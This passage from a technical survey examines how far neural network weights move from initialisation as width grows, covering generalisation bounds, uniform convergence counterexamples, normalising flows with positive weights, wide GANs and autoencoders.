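The tilde hides logarithmic factors, and $c$ is constant apart from such factors. The bound contains no other dependence on width. Its proof removes one layer at a time:

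1. In a linear layer, the weight matrix can move outside the signed sum, since $\sum_i\xi_iWh_i=W\sum_i\xi_ih_i$.
2. The length of the result is at most the spectral norm of $W$ times the length of the remaining sum.
3. That spectral norm is at most the starting spectral norm plus $D$. The starting spectral norm does not grow with width, so each layer contributes a factor that does not grow either.

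The first step does not work for a ReLU network, because each example passes through the nonlinearity before it enters the sum, so the matrix inside the ReLU cannot be moved outside the sum. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that the outputs and gradients of a ReLU network within a fixed distance of initialisation have bounds that do not depend on width. But bounding the size of the outputs does not bound how many patterns of signs they can match. Replacing distance from zero with distance from initialisation improves existing bounds for ReLU networks by a factor of $\sqrt m$, but the bounds still depend on width to some extent.

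Even the linear bound is loose. With five layers, a distance of 10, 60,000 examples and the other constants set to 1, it is about 3,300, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound also grows with the number of examples $n$ if the distance grows at the measured rates. For large $D$, a distance of order $n^{0.25}$ makes the five-layer bound grow as $n^{0.75}$, and a distance of order $n^{0.4}$ makes it grow as $n^{1.5}$.

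Neyshabur and colleagues found a way around the ReLU for networks with one hidden layer, by adding up the capacity neuron by neuron instead of layer by layer. Each neuron contributes the distance it has moved, multiplied by the size of its output weights. Writing $W$ for the hidden weights, $A$ for the output weights and $\gamma$ for the margin, their bound on the test error exceeds the training error at that margin by roughly

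$$\frac{\|A\|_F\left(\|W-W_0\|_F+\|W_0\|_{\mathrm{spec}}\right)}{\gamma\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac mn},$$

leaving out logarithms, the number of classes and the size of the inputs. The second term still grows with width, but it was small at the widths they tested. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, this was the only capacity measure in their comparison that kept falling as networks widened. Older norm-based measures fell at first and then rose. The new measure therefore ranked networks of different widths in a sensible order, although its values were much too large to guarantee a low test error.

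### Why the explanation fails with more data

A useful bound should shrink as the training set grows, at about the same rate as the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter checked two well-known bounds that depend on distance from initialisation and on the spectral norms of the trained layers. For the network of width 1,024, sixteen times as many examples would change the quantities as follows:

| Quantity | Measured growth | Change for 16 times the data |
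|---|---|---|
| Distance from initialisation | at least $n^{0.4}$ | at least 3.0 times |
| The two bounds | at least $n^{0.68}$ | at least 6.6 times |
| Test error | $n^{-0.43}$ | 0.30 times |

The bounds rise while the error falls. This mismatch was milder with 32 examples per batch, where the bounds fell as $n^{-0.23}$ and the test error as $n^{-0.44}$. It was also milder in shallower networks. With one hidden layer of 50,000 neurons, the bounds stayed almost constant, falling as $n^{-0.066}$, while the test error fell as about $n^{-0.35}$. These bounds included the first term of the bound by Neyshabur and colleagues.

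Nagarajan and Kolter argue that a better norm may not fix this. The bounds all rest on uniform convergence, which requires training and test error to be close for every function in a set at once. Their simplest counterexample is a linear classifier that starts at zero. Each input has two parts:

- a short signal, $2yu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$;
- noise $z$ in a very large number of dimensions, with a squared length of about 32.

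One gradient step of size 1 for each example gives signal weights of $2nu$ and noise weights of $\sum_i y_iz_i$. The signal contributes $2nu\cdot 2yu=4y$ to the output on any input. The noise contributes almost nothing on a new input, because random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but it contributes about $32y$ on a training input, because the weights contain that input's own noise vector.

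| Input | Signal | Noise | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New example | $4y$ | about 0 | $4y$ | yes |
| Training example | $4y$ | $32y$ | $36y$ | yes |
| Training example with its noise reversed | $4y$ | $-32y$ | $-28y$ | no |

The classifier is accurate on new data but gets every example in the reversed training set wrong. Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed set is as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform convergence bound must cover nearly all likely samples and all the classifiers that training produces from them, so it must cover at least one classifier together with its reversed set. The best possible bound is therefore close to 1, even though the true test error is close to 0.

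The distance from initialisation in this example is about $6\sqrt n$, of which the noise weights account for $\sqrt{32n}$. The distance grows with the dataset because the weights accumulate noise from every example, but this noise barely affects the classifier's output on new inputs. Since the distance counts all movement equally, it cannot separate movement due to noise from useful movement.

Researchers trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$ as the number of training points $n$ grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. But when the researchers moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified the entire new set.

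These examples show that good performance on new data is compatible with a distance from initialisation that keeps growing. They do not prove that uniform convergence fails for every network. They concern bounds that limit the difference between training and test error in both directions, and training without explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

### Does distance predict the test error?

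*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* tested many measures on more than 10,000 trained models, checking whether models with a higher value of each measure also had a larger gap between training and test accuracy. By default, training stopped at a cross-entropy of 0.1. Each measure's score is its rank correlation with the gap, which is 1 if the two always order pairs of models the same way, 0 if they agree on half of all pairs, and $-1$ if they always disagree.

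On CIFAR-10, distance from initialisation had an overall score of $-0.263$. In about 63% of model pairs, the model whose weights had moved further had the smaller generalisation gap, the opposite of what a capacity measure should show. A measure of sharpness, which reflects how easily small weight changes raise the loss, scored 0.400.

An overall score can mislead if one setting dominates it. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), a benchmark that follows the same approach, avoids a single correlation over all runs for this reason. The earlier study also gives a score for each setting:

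| Setting that varies | Score for distance |
|---|---|
| Dropout | $-0.833$ |
| Learning rate | $-0.718$ |
| Weight decay | $-0.669$ |
| Batch size | $-0.317$ |
| Optimiser | $-0.214$ |
| Width | $-0.166$ |
| Depth | $0.526$ |
| Average | $-0.341$ |

Only depth has the expected sign. The score for learning rate could be strongly negative because larger steps both move the weights further and lead to solutions that generalise better. In that case, the distance would reflect how the network trained more than how complex its final function is.

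The number of parameters always rises with width, and it scored $-0.171$ in the width column, so wider networks had slightly smaller gaps on the whole. If distance from initialisation had always fallen with width, it would have scored about $+0.171$. It actually scored $-0.166$, almost the same as the parameter count, as one would expect if distance had usually risen with width in these models. The correlations alone cannot prove that it did, but they give little support to a general rule that weights move less in wider classifiers.

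## Why do some normalising flows move further as they get wider?

A normalising flow is a generative model that learns the distribution of its training data. Shah, Deshpande and Goyal (2022), in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Normalizing Flows*, compared two types of flow at different widths. In constrained flows, which use positive weights, wider networks ended further from their starting weights after the same number of steps, and with a higher training error. In unconstrained flows, the distance fell with width. Positivity is a likely cause of the difference. Positive contributions add up instead of cancelling, so the output multiplier has to shrink faster as the network widens, and the weights must move further to have the same effect. This explanation comes from a scaling calculation, and the experiments do not separate positivity from the other differences between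 the two types.

### From a density to an increasing map

Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, describe a flow as a simple base distribution combined with a series of invertible transformations. The base is often a standard normal distribution. The flow $f$ maps a data point $x$ to a point $f(x)$ in the base distribution, and the density of the data follows from the change-of-variables formula:

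$$p(x)=q(f(x))\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where $q$ is the base density. The determinant measures how much the map stretches space around $x$. In one dimension it is just the slope. If $q$ is the standard normal density and $f(x)=x/2$, the density at zero is $0.40\times0.5=0.20$, which is the correct value for a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.

To generate new data, one draws a point from the base distribution and applies the inverse of $f$. Kobyzev and Prince (2019) note in *Normalizing Flows* that sampling and density evaluation can both be exact and efficient, which is unusual among generative models.

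Training maximises the density of the training examples. For a standard normal base in one dimension, this means minimising the average of

$$L(x)=\frac{f(x)^2}{2}-\log f'(x).$$

The first term favours outputs near zero, where the base density is high, and the second favours a steep slope at the data points. Unlike the squared loss in the earlier calculations, this loss has no target value for each example and depends on the network's slope as well as its output.

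The slope must be positive everywhere, both for the logarithm to exist and for the map to be invertible. In $d$ dimensions, the $i$th output of an autoregressive flow depends only on the first $i$ inputs, so the matrix of derivatives is triangular and its determinant is the product of the $d$ slopes $\partial f_i/\partial x_i$. The $i$th output therefore only has to increase with the $i$th input.

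For example, one of the test datasets of Shah and colleagues mixes two normal distributions with means of $-2.5$ and $2.5$ and standard deviations of 1. With equal weights, the correct map has a slope of 0.63 at each mean but only 0.04 at zero, where data are rare. A straight-line map can only turn a normal base into another normal distribution, and the best such fit puts about 8 times the true density at zero.

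### Two ways to keep the map increasing

A constrained flow restricts the signs of its weights. In one dimension, the version that Shah and colleagues analyse is

$$f(x)=c\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\tanh(w_jx+b_j),\qquad a_j>0,\quad w_j>0,$$

where $c$ is an output multiplier that depends only on the width. Because tanh is an increasing function, every term increases with $x$, and so does the sum. In higher dimensions, each output has its own network, and only the weights on that output's own input need to be positive. Shah and colleagues write in a poster on the same work that most flows are of this type, including the neural autoregressive flow and the block neural autoregressive flow.

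The choice of tanh matters. The slope of a ReLU network jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off, so the loss would jump too. A convex activation function would make the whole map convex, so its slope could never decrease and it couldn't match the correct map for the two-Gaussian data, whose slope first falls and then rises.

Existing constrained flows usually train unrestricted numbers, then square them or apply another positive function to obtain the weights. This complicates the theory because the network's linear approximation is no longer linear in the trained numbers. Shah and colleagues instead draw positive starting weights from a half-normal distribution, the distribution of a normal variable's absolute value. After each SGD step, they reset any restricted weight that falls below a small positive constant to that constant.

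An unconstrained flow uses a network $N$ with weights of either sign to model the slope:

$$f(x)=\int_{-1}^{x}\psi(N(t))\,dt,\qquad N(t)=\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_jt+b_j).$$

The function $\psi(u)$ equals $e^u$ for negative $u$ and $u+1$ otherwise, so the slope is always positive. An output of $N=-1$ gives a slope of 0.37, and $N=1$ gives a slope of 2. The computer approximates the integral by adding up the areas of $Q$ thin rectangles. Shah and colleagues use an exponential base distribution because it makes the loss of the linearised network convex.

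### Distances and training errors at different widths

Their main experiments used synthetic datasets of 10,000 points each. The paper mentions five such datasets but describes four:

| Dataset | Dimensions | Hidden layers, constrained flow | Hidden layers, unconstrained flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of two normal distributions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixture of three beta distributions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
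| Grid pattern | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Mixture of ten normal distributions | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Shah and colleagues froze the output weights and trained the hidden weights and biases with batches of 32. For the constrained flows, they initialised the hidden weights and biases with a variance parameter of either 1 or $1/m$. In each comparison, they used the same learning rate at every width and measured the networks after a fixed number of steps. The results are averages over five runs.

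| Measured after a fixed number of steps | Constrained, wider | Unconstrained, wider |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | higher | lower or about equal |
| Distance from initialisation | longer | shorter |

The rise in training error appeared with both initialisations and at several learning rates. Shah and colleagues call the result surprising because wider supervised networks usually train faster at a fixed learning rate, and Nagarajan and Kolter had found no comparable growth in distance in classifiers. In the poster, Shah and colleagues say they know of no other application of neural networks with this trend.

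Shah and colleagues compare training curves from one-dimensional runs at widths of 100 and 400, and at widths of 1,600 and 6,400. The narrower constrained flow had the lower error throughout, except in one comparison with a learning rate of 0.025, where training at width 6,400 was very unstable. The biases moved further in the wider flow, most clearly between 1,600 and 6,400, though on the mixture of two normal distributions they moved about equally far at widths of 100 and 400. The paper plots the hidden weights separately but makes this comparison only for the biases. In unconstrained flows, both weights and biases moved much less at larger widths.

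The reported trends show only the direction of change, with no fitted exponents, so the experiments cannot distinguish growth as $\sqrt m$ from much slower growth. The scale of the output weights also adds uncertainty, because Shah and colleagues chose it from 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25 according to the training error after a fixed number of steps. If the chosen scale differed between widths, that alone could change the distance in the linear model by a factor of up to 1.7.

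Shah and colleagues ran one experiment on real data, using MiniBooNE, a particle-physics dataset with about 30,000 examples in 43 dimensions. They adapted the published code for a block neural autoregressive flow and for an unconstrained flow, with three hidden layers and a learning rate of 0.001. As width increased, training error rose in the constrained flow and fell in the unconstrained one. They report only training error for this dataset, so the result supports the difference in training speed but does not show how far the weights moved.

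### Does the trend hold at equal training error?

Shah and colleagues conclude that a wider constrained flow must also move further to reach the same training error. After a fixed number of steps, the wider flow has a higher error and is further from its initialisation. It needs more steps to match the narrower flow's error, and if its distance does not shrink during those steps, it will still be further from its initialisation when the errors are equal.

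One can also make the comparison without extending the run. The narrower flow must have passed the wider flow's final error at some earlier step, and if its distance grew steadily during training, it was even closer to its initialisation then. Both versions of the comparison rely on steady growth, as does the opposite conclusion for unconstrained flows.

In a linear model with squared loss and very small steps, the distance is guaranteed to grow steadily because each component of the displacement moves directly towards its final value. The flow experiments used a different loss and noisy batches, and in constrained flows SGD could push weights back to the boundary. Shah and colleagues plot error and distance for each epoch, but they compare the widths without discussing whether any distance fell during a run. The conclusion is plausible for the stable runs. To confirm it, one would read off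 each network's distance when it first reaches a common training error.

### Positive contributions do not cancel

Shah and colleagues do not derive how the distance should scale with width, but the method used for two-layer networks gives an estimate. Suppose every output weight is 1 and the hidden weights and biases start at order 1. The slope of the constrained flow at zero is

$$f'(0)=c\sum_{j=1}^m w_j\tanh'(b_j).$$

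The terms are all positive and average about 0.48, so their sum is about $0.48m$. With the neural-tangent multiplier $c=1/\sqrt m$, the starting slope would be about 4.8 at width 100 and 48 at width 10,000. The correct slope for the two-Gaussian data is below 1 at both the means and the midpoint. The flow needs $c=1/m$ to start with a slope of order 1 at every width.

A constrained flow requires all the products $a_jw_j$ to be positive, which prevents the terms from cancelling. Positive output weights alone would not prevent this, because $w_j$ could still be negative. If the output weights could have either sign, the terms would mostly cancel, and the multiplier $1/\sqrt m$ would be small enough, as in the neural-tangent parameterisation.

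The smaller multiplier reduces the tangent kernel. At $x=1$, the kernel for the trained hidden weights and biases is about $0.70\,c^2m$. Raising the output there by 1 in the linearised network takes a distance of $1/\sqrt K$:

| | $m=100$ | $m=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, either sign, $c=1/\sqrt m$ | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Distance, positive weights, $c=1/m$ | 12 | 120 |
| Norm of the starting weights and biases | 14 | 141 |

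This is the same growth as in the mean-field calculation. The relative distance with positive weights is about 85% at both widths, so the linear approximation is unreliable, but the growth does not depend on that approximation. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so the gradient of the output at $x=1$ is at most $\sqrt{2/m}$ long. By the bound of Liu and colleagues, raising the output by 1 takes a distance of at least $\sqrt{m/2}$, or about 7 and 71 at the two widths. The derivative of the flow's slope with respect to each weight is also proportional to $c$, so adding the slope term to the loss does not remove the factor of $\sqrt m$.

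The result changes if the hidden weights start smaller. The table below gives the largest multiplier that keeps the starting function and its slope at order 1, and the resulting distance in the linear model.

| Starting hidden weights | Signs | Multiplier $c$ | Kernel | Distance in the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| order 1 | either | $1/\sqrt m$ | constant | constant |
| order 1 | positive | $1/m$ | $1/m$ | $\sqrt m$ |
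| order $1/\sqrt m$ | either | 1 | $m$ | $1/\sqrt m$ |
| order $1/\sqrt m$ | positive | $1/\sqrt m$ | constant | constant |

The positivity constraint increases the distance by a factor of $\sqrt m$ at either starting scale. The third row also applies to the unconstrained flows, which have hidden weights of order $1/\sqrt m$ and no multiplier. It predicts that the distance falls with width, as Shah and colleagues measured. The last row predicts that the distance stays constant with width for constrained flows with small starting weights, but the measured distance grew. The linear model leaves out the shape of tanh, which adds further distance in that case.

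### Small starting weights and nearly linear maps

Near zero, $\tanh(u)$ is almost equal to $u$. A constrained flow with tiny hidden weights and biases is therefore almost a straight line in $x$, and small changes to the weights only produce another straight line. The map can bend only if some neurons reach the curved part of tanh.

The difference between $u$ and $\tanh(u)$ is never more than $0.27u^2$. Adding this up over the neurons, for inputs between $-1$ and 1 and output weights of 1, shows that $f$ differs from a straight line by at most $0.54\,c\,\|\theta\|^2$, where $\theta$ contains the hidden weights and biases. With $c=1/\sqrt m$, a map that bends away from its line by 0.5 requires

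$$\|\theta_T\|\ge 0.96\,m^{1/4}.$$

The starting norm is only about 1.4 at any width, so the distance must be at least 1.6 at a width of 100 and 8.2 at a width of 10,000. A nonlinear target makes the distance grow at least as fast as $m^{1/4}$, even though the linear model predicts a constant distance. With $c=1/m$, the same bound grows as $\sqrt m$. The distance therefore grows at both starting scales once a constrained flow has fitted data that need a curved map.

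Shah and colleagues prove a related result about training. Let $s_w$ be the scale of the starting hidden weights, $s_a$ that of the output weights, $\epsilon$ the desired accuracy and $C$ a measure of the correct map's complexity. Their first theorem covers $s_w$ between $1/\sqrt m$ and roughly $\epsilon/C$, up to logarithmic factors, with a learning rate of order $\epsilon/(m\,c\,s_a^2\log m)$ and a number of steps of order $C/\epsilon^2$. Similar choices are enough to prove that supervised training succeeds, but in a sufficiently wide constrained flow they produce a function within order $\epsilon$ of a linear one, with probability at least 0.9.

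The proof first shows that each neuron moves by at most order $1/m$. The inputs to the tanh functions therefore stay near zero, where the slope of tanh is close to 1, so the trained part of the network is nearly linear in $x$.

The learning rate limits what this theorem can explain. The full version requires a multiplier small enough for the starting output to be at most of order $\epsilon$. At $s_w=1/\sqrt m$, this means $c$ falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt m$. Since $m$ neurons each move by order $1/m$, their combined effect on the output is at most proportional to $c$, which goes to zero as the network widens. The flow therefore stays close to its starting function, and the result is nearly linear partly because the network has trained so little. The theorem shows that a recipe from supervised learning fails here, but it leaves open whether larger steps or more of them would succeed.

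### A small displacement has too little effect

The second theorem covers larger starting weights, with $s_w$ up to 1. Shah and colleagues split the linearised network into a fixed part, which depends only on the starting weights, and a trained part. The trained part has to supply the difference between the correct map and the fixed part. Its size is at most about

$$c\,\max_j a_j\,\sum_{j=1}^m\bigl(\|\Delta w_j\|+|\Delta b_j|\bigr),$$

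where $\Delta$ denotes the change during training. If the sum of these movements is smaller than order $1/(s_a s_w\,c\,m^{k}\log m)$ for some positive constant $k$, the trained part is at most of order $1/(s_w m^k)$, apart from logarithms. With $s_w=1$, it vanishes as the network widens.

Existing proofs require the weights to move so little that the network stays close to its linear approximation. In constrained flows, weights that move this little cannot fit a general target. With $c=1/m$ and $s_a=1$, by the formula, the neurons' individual movements must add up to at least order $m$ to change the output by 1. The average neuron must then move by at least order 1, so the total L2 distance is at least of order $\sqrt m$, as in the direct calculation.

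The theorem does not show that training fails beyond this point. Shah and colleagues argue that the displacement must be small using an upper bound on the gap between the network's slope and that of its linearised version. When the weights move further, this bound becomes too large to be useful, but the actual gap may still be small. Even if the linear approximation breaks down, the network can still learn, as networks do in the feature-learning regime. The paper describes the analysis of moderately wide networks outside the linear regime as an open problem, even for supervised learning.

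### Wider flows can first move less

The theorems also appear to conflict with the measurements. In the first theorem, each of the $m$ neurons moves by at most order $1/m$, so the total distance after the allotted steps is at most of order $1/\sqrt m$. This bound falls with width, whereas the measured distance rose.

The stage of training can explain this, as it did for the linear model with one training example. Suppose a flow becomes four times as wide and its kernel falls to a quarter of its size, as with $c=1/m$. The table applies the linear model to the narrow and wide networks at the same learning rate and number of steps, with the narrow network's final distance set to 1.

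| Stage | Narrow: residual left | Narrow: distance | Wide: residual left | Wide: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 0.50 | 84% | 0.32 |
| Crossover | 9% | 0.91 | 54% | 0.91 |
| Later | 1% | 0.99 | 32% | 1.37 |
| Fully trained | 0% | 1.00 | 0% | 2.00 |

Early on, the wide network moves less because its gradients are smaller. It overtakes the narrow network in distance only after removing nearly half of its residual. From then until both have finished training, it has a higher error and has moved further, which is the pattern in the constrained flows. If the positivity calculation describes these experiments, most runs must have passed this crossover. A much shorter experiment with the same networks could have shown the opposite trend in distance. At equal residuals, however, the wide network has always moved twice as far.

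### The guarantee for unconstrained flows

For unconstrained flows, Shah and colleagues prove that wide networks learn successfully. The theorem covers data whose correct map has a slope of the form $\psi(\cdot)$, where the argument is a two-layer network with smooth activation functions and bounded weights. In its informal version, it requires:

- a width and a number of training examples of at least $C/\epsilon^2$;
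- at least order $C/\epsilon^2$ steps of SGD;
- at least order $C/\epsilon$ rectangles for each integral.

With probability at least 0.9, the expected loss on new data, averaged over the training steps, is then within order $\epsilon$ of the best possible loss. This excess loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and learned distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ.

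The proof follows the same plan as those for supervised networks. It linearises $N$ but keeps the outer function $\psi$, shows that a nearby setting of the weights fits the data, and then shows that the real and linearised networks stay close during training. Each neuron moves by at most order $1/m$, apart from logarithms and factors that depend on accuracy, so the total distance falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt m$. This bound agrees with the calculation above and with the direction of the measured trend.

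A movement of order $1/m$ is enough here because the unconstrained flow has no shrinking multiplier, so $m$ small changes add up to a change of order 1. The ReLU also helps because whether a neuron is active depends only on the sign of its input. Even a network with tiny weights can therefore learn a nonlinear function through small changes.

The proof requires widths far too large to be practical. The informal requirement is $C/\epsilon^2$, but $C$ itself contains further powers of $1/\epsilon$. The detailed condition contains a factor of $1/\epsilon^8$, which is 100 million for $\epsilon=0.1$. The largest width mentioned in the discussion of the training curves was 6,400, so the theorem does not explain why those networks trained well.

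### Other differences between the two types

Positivity is only one of several differences between the flows that Shah and colleagues compared:

| | Constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| Network models | the map | its slope |
| Signs | positive where needed | either |
| Activation function | tanh | ReLU |
| Output multiplier | depends on width | none |
| Base distribution | normal | exponential |
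| Training | SGD with resets | SGD |

Any of these could affect the distance. The calculation also depends on the multiplier. The paper says only that it is a function of width, chosen to compensate for overparameterisation. If the multiplier in the experiments fell more slowly with width than assumed here, the starting slopes would have grown with width, and the slower training could have had a different cause.

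One could isolate the effect of positivity in a regression task by training two tanh networks on the same increasing function with squared loss and restricting the weights to be positive in only one of them. Giving both networks the same multiplier would test whether the sign restriction matters by itself, and giving each the largest multiplier that keeps its starting output at order 1 would test the scaling argument. The networks should be compared at equal training error.

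It would also help to report the relative distance. In constrained flows with hidden weights of order 1, the starting norm grows as $\sqrt m$, so a distance that grows more slowly than this shrinks relative to the starting weights. The measured growth therefore does not by itself show that wider flows are further from the lazy regime. With a starting variance of $1/m$, the norm of the hidden weights and biases stays constant in one dimension, so any growth in distance is also growth in relative distance.

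The theory of Shah and colleagues covers a single autoregressive map with one hidden layer, but flows used in practice often compose several invertible maps. They leave open how width affects composed flows, coupling flows and residual flows, the last two of which make their maps invertible in other ways.

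## Do GANs, autoencoders and diffusion models stay near their starting weights?

Sufficiently wide GANs, autoencoders and diffusion models can stay close to their starting weights relative to the size of those weights. Proofs of this cover GANs and diffusion models with one hidden layer, at widths far beyond practical use. It is less clear whether practical models do the same. Experiments on them mostly measure sample quality, memorisation or the tangent kernel rather than how far the weights move, and a network can produce good samples or memorise its data whether its weights stay close or move far.

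| Model | Proved or calculated | Measured | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | generator's distance has a bound that does not grow with width | sample quality, stability of training | linear discriminator, frozen output weights |
| Autoencoder, image generator | distance in the linear model | – | network stays close to its linear expansion |
| Diffusion model | wide two-layer networks follow a nearly fixed kernel | memorisation time, kernel eigenvalues | small weight movement at infinite width |

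### A GAN that matches averages

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random noise vectors into artificial examples, and the discriminator learns to tell these from real ones. In *Understanding Overparameterization in Generative Adversarial Networks*, Balaji, Sajedi and colleagues (2021) asked whether wide GANs train lazily, with both networks staying near their starting weights.

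Their theory covers a generator with one hidden layer,

$$G(z)=V\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wz),$$

where $z$ is a noise vector with $d$ entries and $G(z)$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ entries. Only the $m$ by $d$ matrix $W$ trains, while $V$ keeps its random starting values. The discriminator is a linear function $u\cdot x$ of an example $x$, with a penalty of $\|u\|^2/2$ on its weights.

This discriminator can detect only a difference between the average real example and the average generated one. If it always takes its best possible value, the generator's loss becomes

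$$L(W)=\tfrac12\|f(W)-\bar x\|^2,$$

where $f(W)$ is the average generated example and $\bar x$ the average real one. The GAN has become a regression problem with squared loss and a single vector-valued target. A generator could therefore reach zero loss on photographs of faces by producing the same blurred average face every time.

Balaji and colleagues prove that training drives this loss to zero if

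$$m\ge C\,d_{\text{out}}\,d^4(\log d)^3,$$

where $C$ is a constant. The starting weights must also be large enough compared with $\bar x$. The condition does not involve the number of examples, because the generator has to match only their average. But for noise vectors of 100 entries and colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, it requires a width of about $3\times10^{13}$ even with $C=1$. The guaranteed speed is also low. With an optimal discriminator and the largest permitted learning rate, the bound on the error halves about every 173,000 steps.

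### Why the radius does not grow with width

The proof for an optimal discriminator requires the generator's gradients to stay nearly constant within a ball around the starting weights. The radius of the ball is

$$R=\frac{3\,\|f(\theta_0)-y\|}{\alpha}.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting $W$, $y$ is the target $\bar x$, and $2\alpha$ is a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the starting Jacobian, the matrix of output gradients. In the linear model, the weights have to move at most $\|f(\theta_0)-y\|/(2\alpha)$ to remove the residual, and the radius is 6 times this bound.

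Both parts of the fraction grow with width. The generator has no $1/\sqrt m$ multiplier, so its starting output has a length of order $\sqrt m$. The bound $\alpha$ also grows as $\sqrt m$, since every hidden neuron adds to the squared gradient. Writing $s_w$, $s_v$ and $s_z$ for the standard deviations of the entries of $W$, $V$ and $z$, the estimates in the paper give

$$R\lesssim s_w\sqrt{d\,d_{\text{out}}}+\frac{\|\bar x\|}{s_vs_z\sqrt m},$$

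apart from constants. The first term does not depend on width and the second vanishes. The starting norm of $W$ is about $s_w\sqrt{md}$, so the relative distance falls as $1/\sqrt m$.

The gradients are known to stay nearly constant within a radius that grows with the size of the starting weights, as $s_w\sqrt m/(d\log d)^{3/2}$. Requiring $R$ to be smaller than this radius gives the theorem's width condition.

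With many noise vectors and a small $\bar x$, the linear model moves by about $s_w\sqrt{d\,d_{\text{out}}}$. For $d=10$, $d_{\text{out}}=100$ and $s_w=1$, this gives:

| | $m=10{,}000$ | $m=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, linear model | 32 | 32 |
| Norm of the starting $W$ | 316 | 3,162 |
| Relative distance | 10% | 1% |

Most of this movement cancels the generator's random starting output, which at large widths has a much larger norm than the data average $\bar x$. If neurons were paired with opposite output weights so that the starting output was zero, the residual would be only $\bar x$, and the distance would fall as $1/\sqrt m$. The constant distance therefore depends on the starting output as well as on the width.

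This proof defines the ball by the spectral norm of the change in $W$, so a generator that stays within L2 distance $R$ of its starting weights also stays inside the ball. Balaji and colleagues bound the L2 distance directly for a discriminator that trains alongside the generator. That bound is much larger but also stays constant as the width grows.

### Training against a moving discriminator

In practice the discriminator takes only one or a few steps for each generator step, so it lags behind. With $r_t=f(W_t)-\bar x$ as the error in the average and $J$ as the starting Jacobian, the linearised training steps are

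$$u_{t+1}=(1-\mu)u_t+\mu r_t,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta J^\top u_t,$$

where $\mu$ and $\eta$ are the two learning rates. The discriminator's weights $u_t$ are a running average of past errors.

Every generator step is still a combination of the rows of $J$, so if training converges, the linearised generator ends at the shortest displacement that matches the averages, as in ordinary regression. The discriminator's lag can change the path the weights take, but not their final distance from initialisation.

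A slow discriminator can lengthen the generator's path. It still reflects old errors when the averages first match, so it can push the generator past the target and then back. In the linear model, this overshoot happens when $\eta$ times an eigenvalue of the tangent kernel exceeds $\mu/4$. Balaji and colleagues prevent the oscillation by requiring a discriminator learning rate large enough to keep this product below $\mu/8$.

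The final distance from initialisation can also understate how much weights moved during training. In the theorem, the discriminator's weights start at zero and return to zero at the solution, because no difference in averages remains. Their final distance is therefore zero, even though they determined every change in the generator.

### Practical GANs

Balaji and colleagues also trained two common types of convolutional GAN, DCGAN and a residual GAN, on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They varied the width, meaning the number of filters per layer, and kept it the same in the generator and discriminator. Their main measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares features of real and generated images and is lower for better samples.

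FID improved as width increased to about 64 filters for DCGAN and 128 for the residual GAN, then levelled off. Wider DCGANs also trained faster and more steadily. On MNIST, FID for a fully connected GAN got slightly worse as the width increased from 1,024 to 2,048.

These results show that width usually helps, but not whether training was lazy. Geiger and colleagues trained classifiers whose test error fell with width in both the lazy and feature-learning regimes, so better samples from a wider GAN could come from either. The discriminators in these GANs are also deep networks whose features can change, so the generator lacks the fixed target that the theorem relies on.

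### Autoencoders

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input. Its encoder converts the input $x$ into hidden values, and its decoder converts these back into an approximation of $x$. The linear model used for classifiers gives a prediction for the simplest version,

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x),$$

where each $a_j$ is now a vector of $d$ decoder weights. Suppose all weights start at unit size, the starting output is zero, and the network has to reproduce one input of length 1.

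The encoder and decoder weights each contribute 1/2 to the kernel, so the total distance is 1 at any large width. Each layer moves by about 0.71. Training only the encoder would halve the kernel and raise the total distance to 1.41. With 10 input dimensions, the whole network's relative distance is about 2.2% at a width of 100 and 0.22% at 10,000.

Some autoencoders use the same weights in the encoder and decoder, so that $a_j=w_j$, which changes the scaling. An active neuron then contributes $(w_j\cdot x)^2$ in the direction of the input. This is never negative, so the network needs a multiplier of $1/m$, as in normalising flows with positive weights.

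With this multiplier, the starting output is on average $x/2$. The kernel in the direction of $x$ is $2/m$, so removing the remaining error of 1/2 takes a distance of about $0.35\sqrt m$:

| Shared weights, $d=10$ | $m=100$ | $m=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, linear model | 3.5 | 35 |
| Starting norm | 32 | 316 |
| Relative distance | 11% | 11% |

The table leaves out random variation in the starting output, which adds slightly to the distance at the smaller width. Sharing weights can make the distance grow as $\sqrt m$ instead of staying constant, even with the same task and activation function. Both results are predictions of the linear model, which is less reliable for shared weights because the relative distance does not shrink.

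### Fitting an image and fitting noise

An untrained image generator is a convolutional network that starts with random weights and learns to reproduce a single image from a fixed input. Its mathematics is close to that of the simple GAN. Balaji and colleagues adapted their lemma, which limits how much their generator's gradients change, from Van Veen and colleagues' work on untrained image generators.

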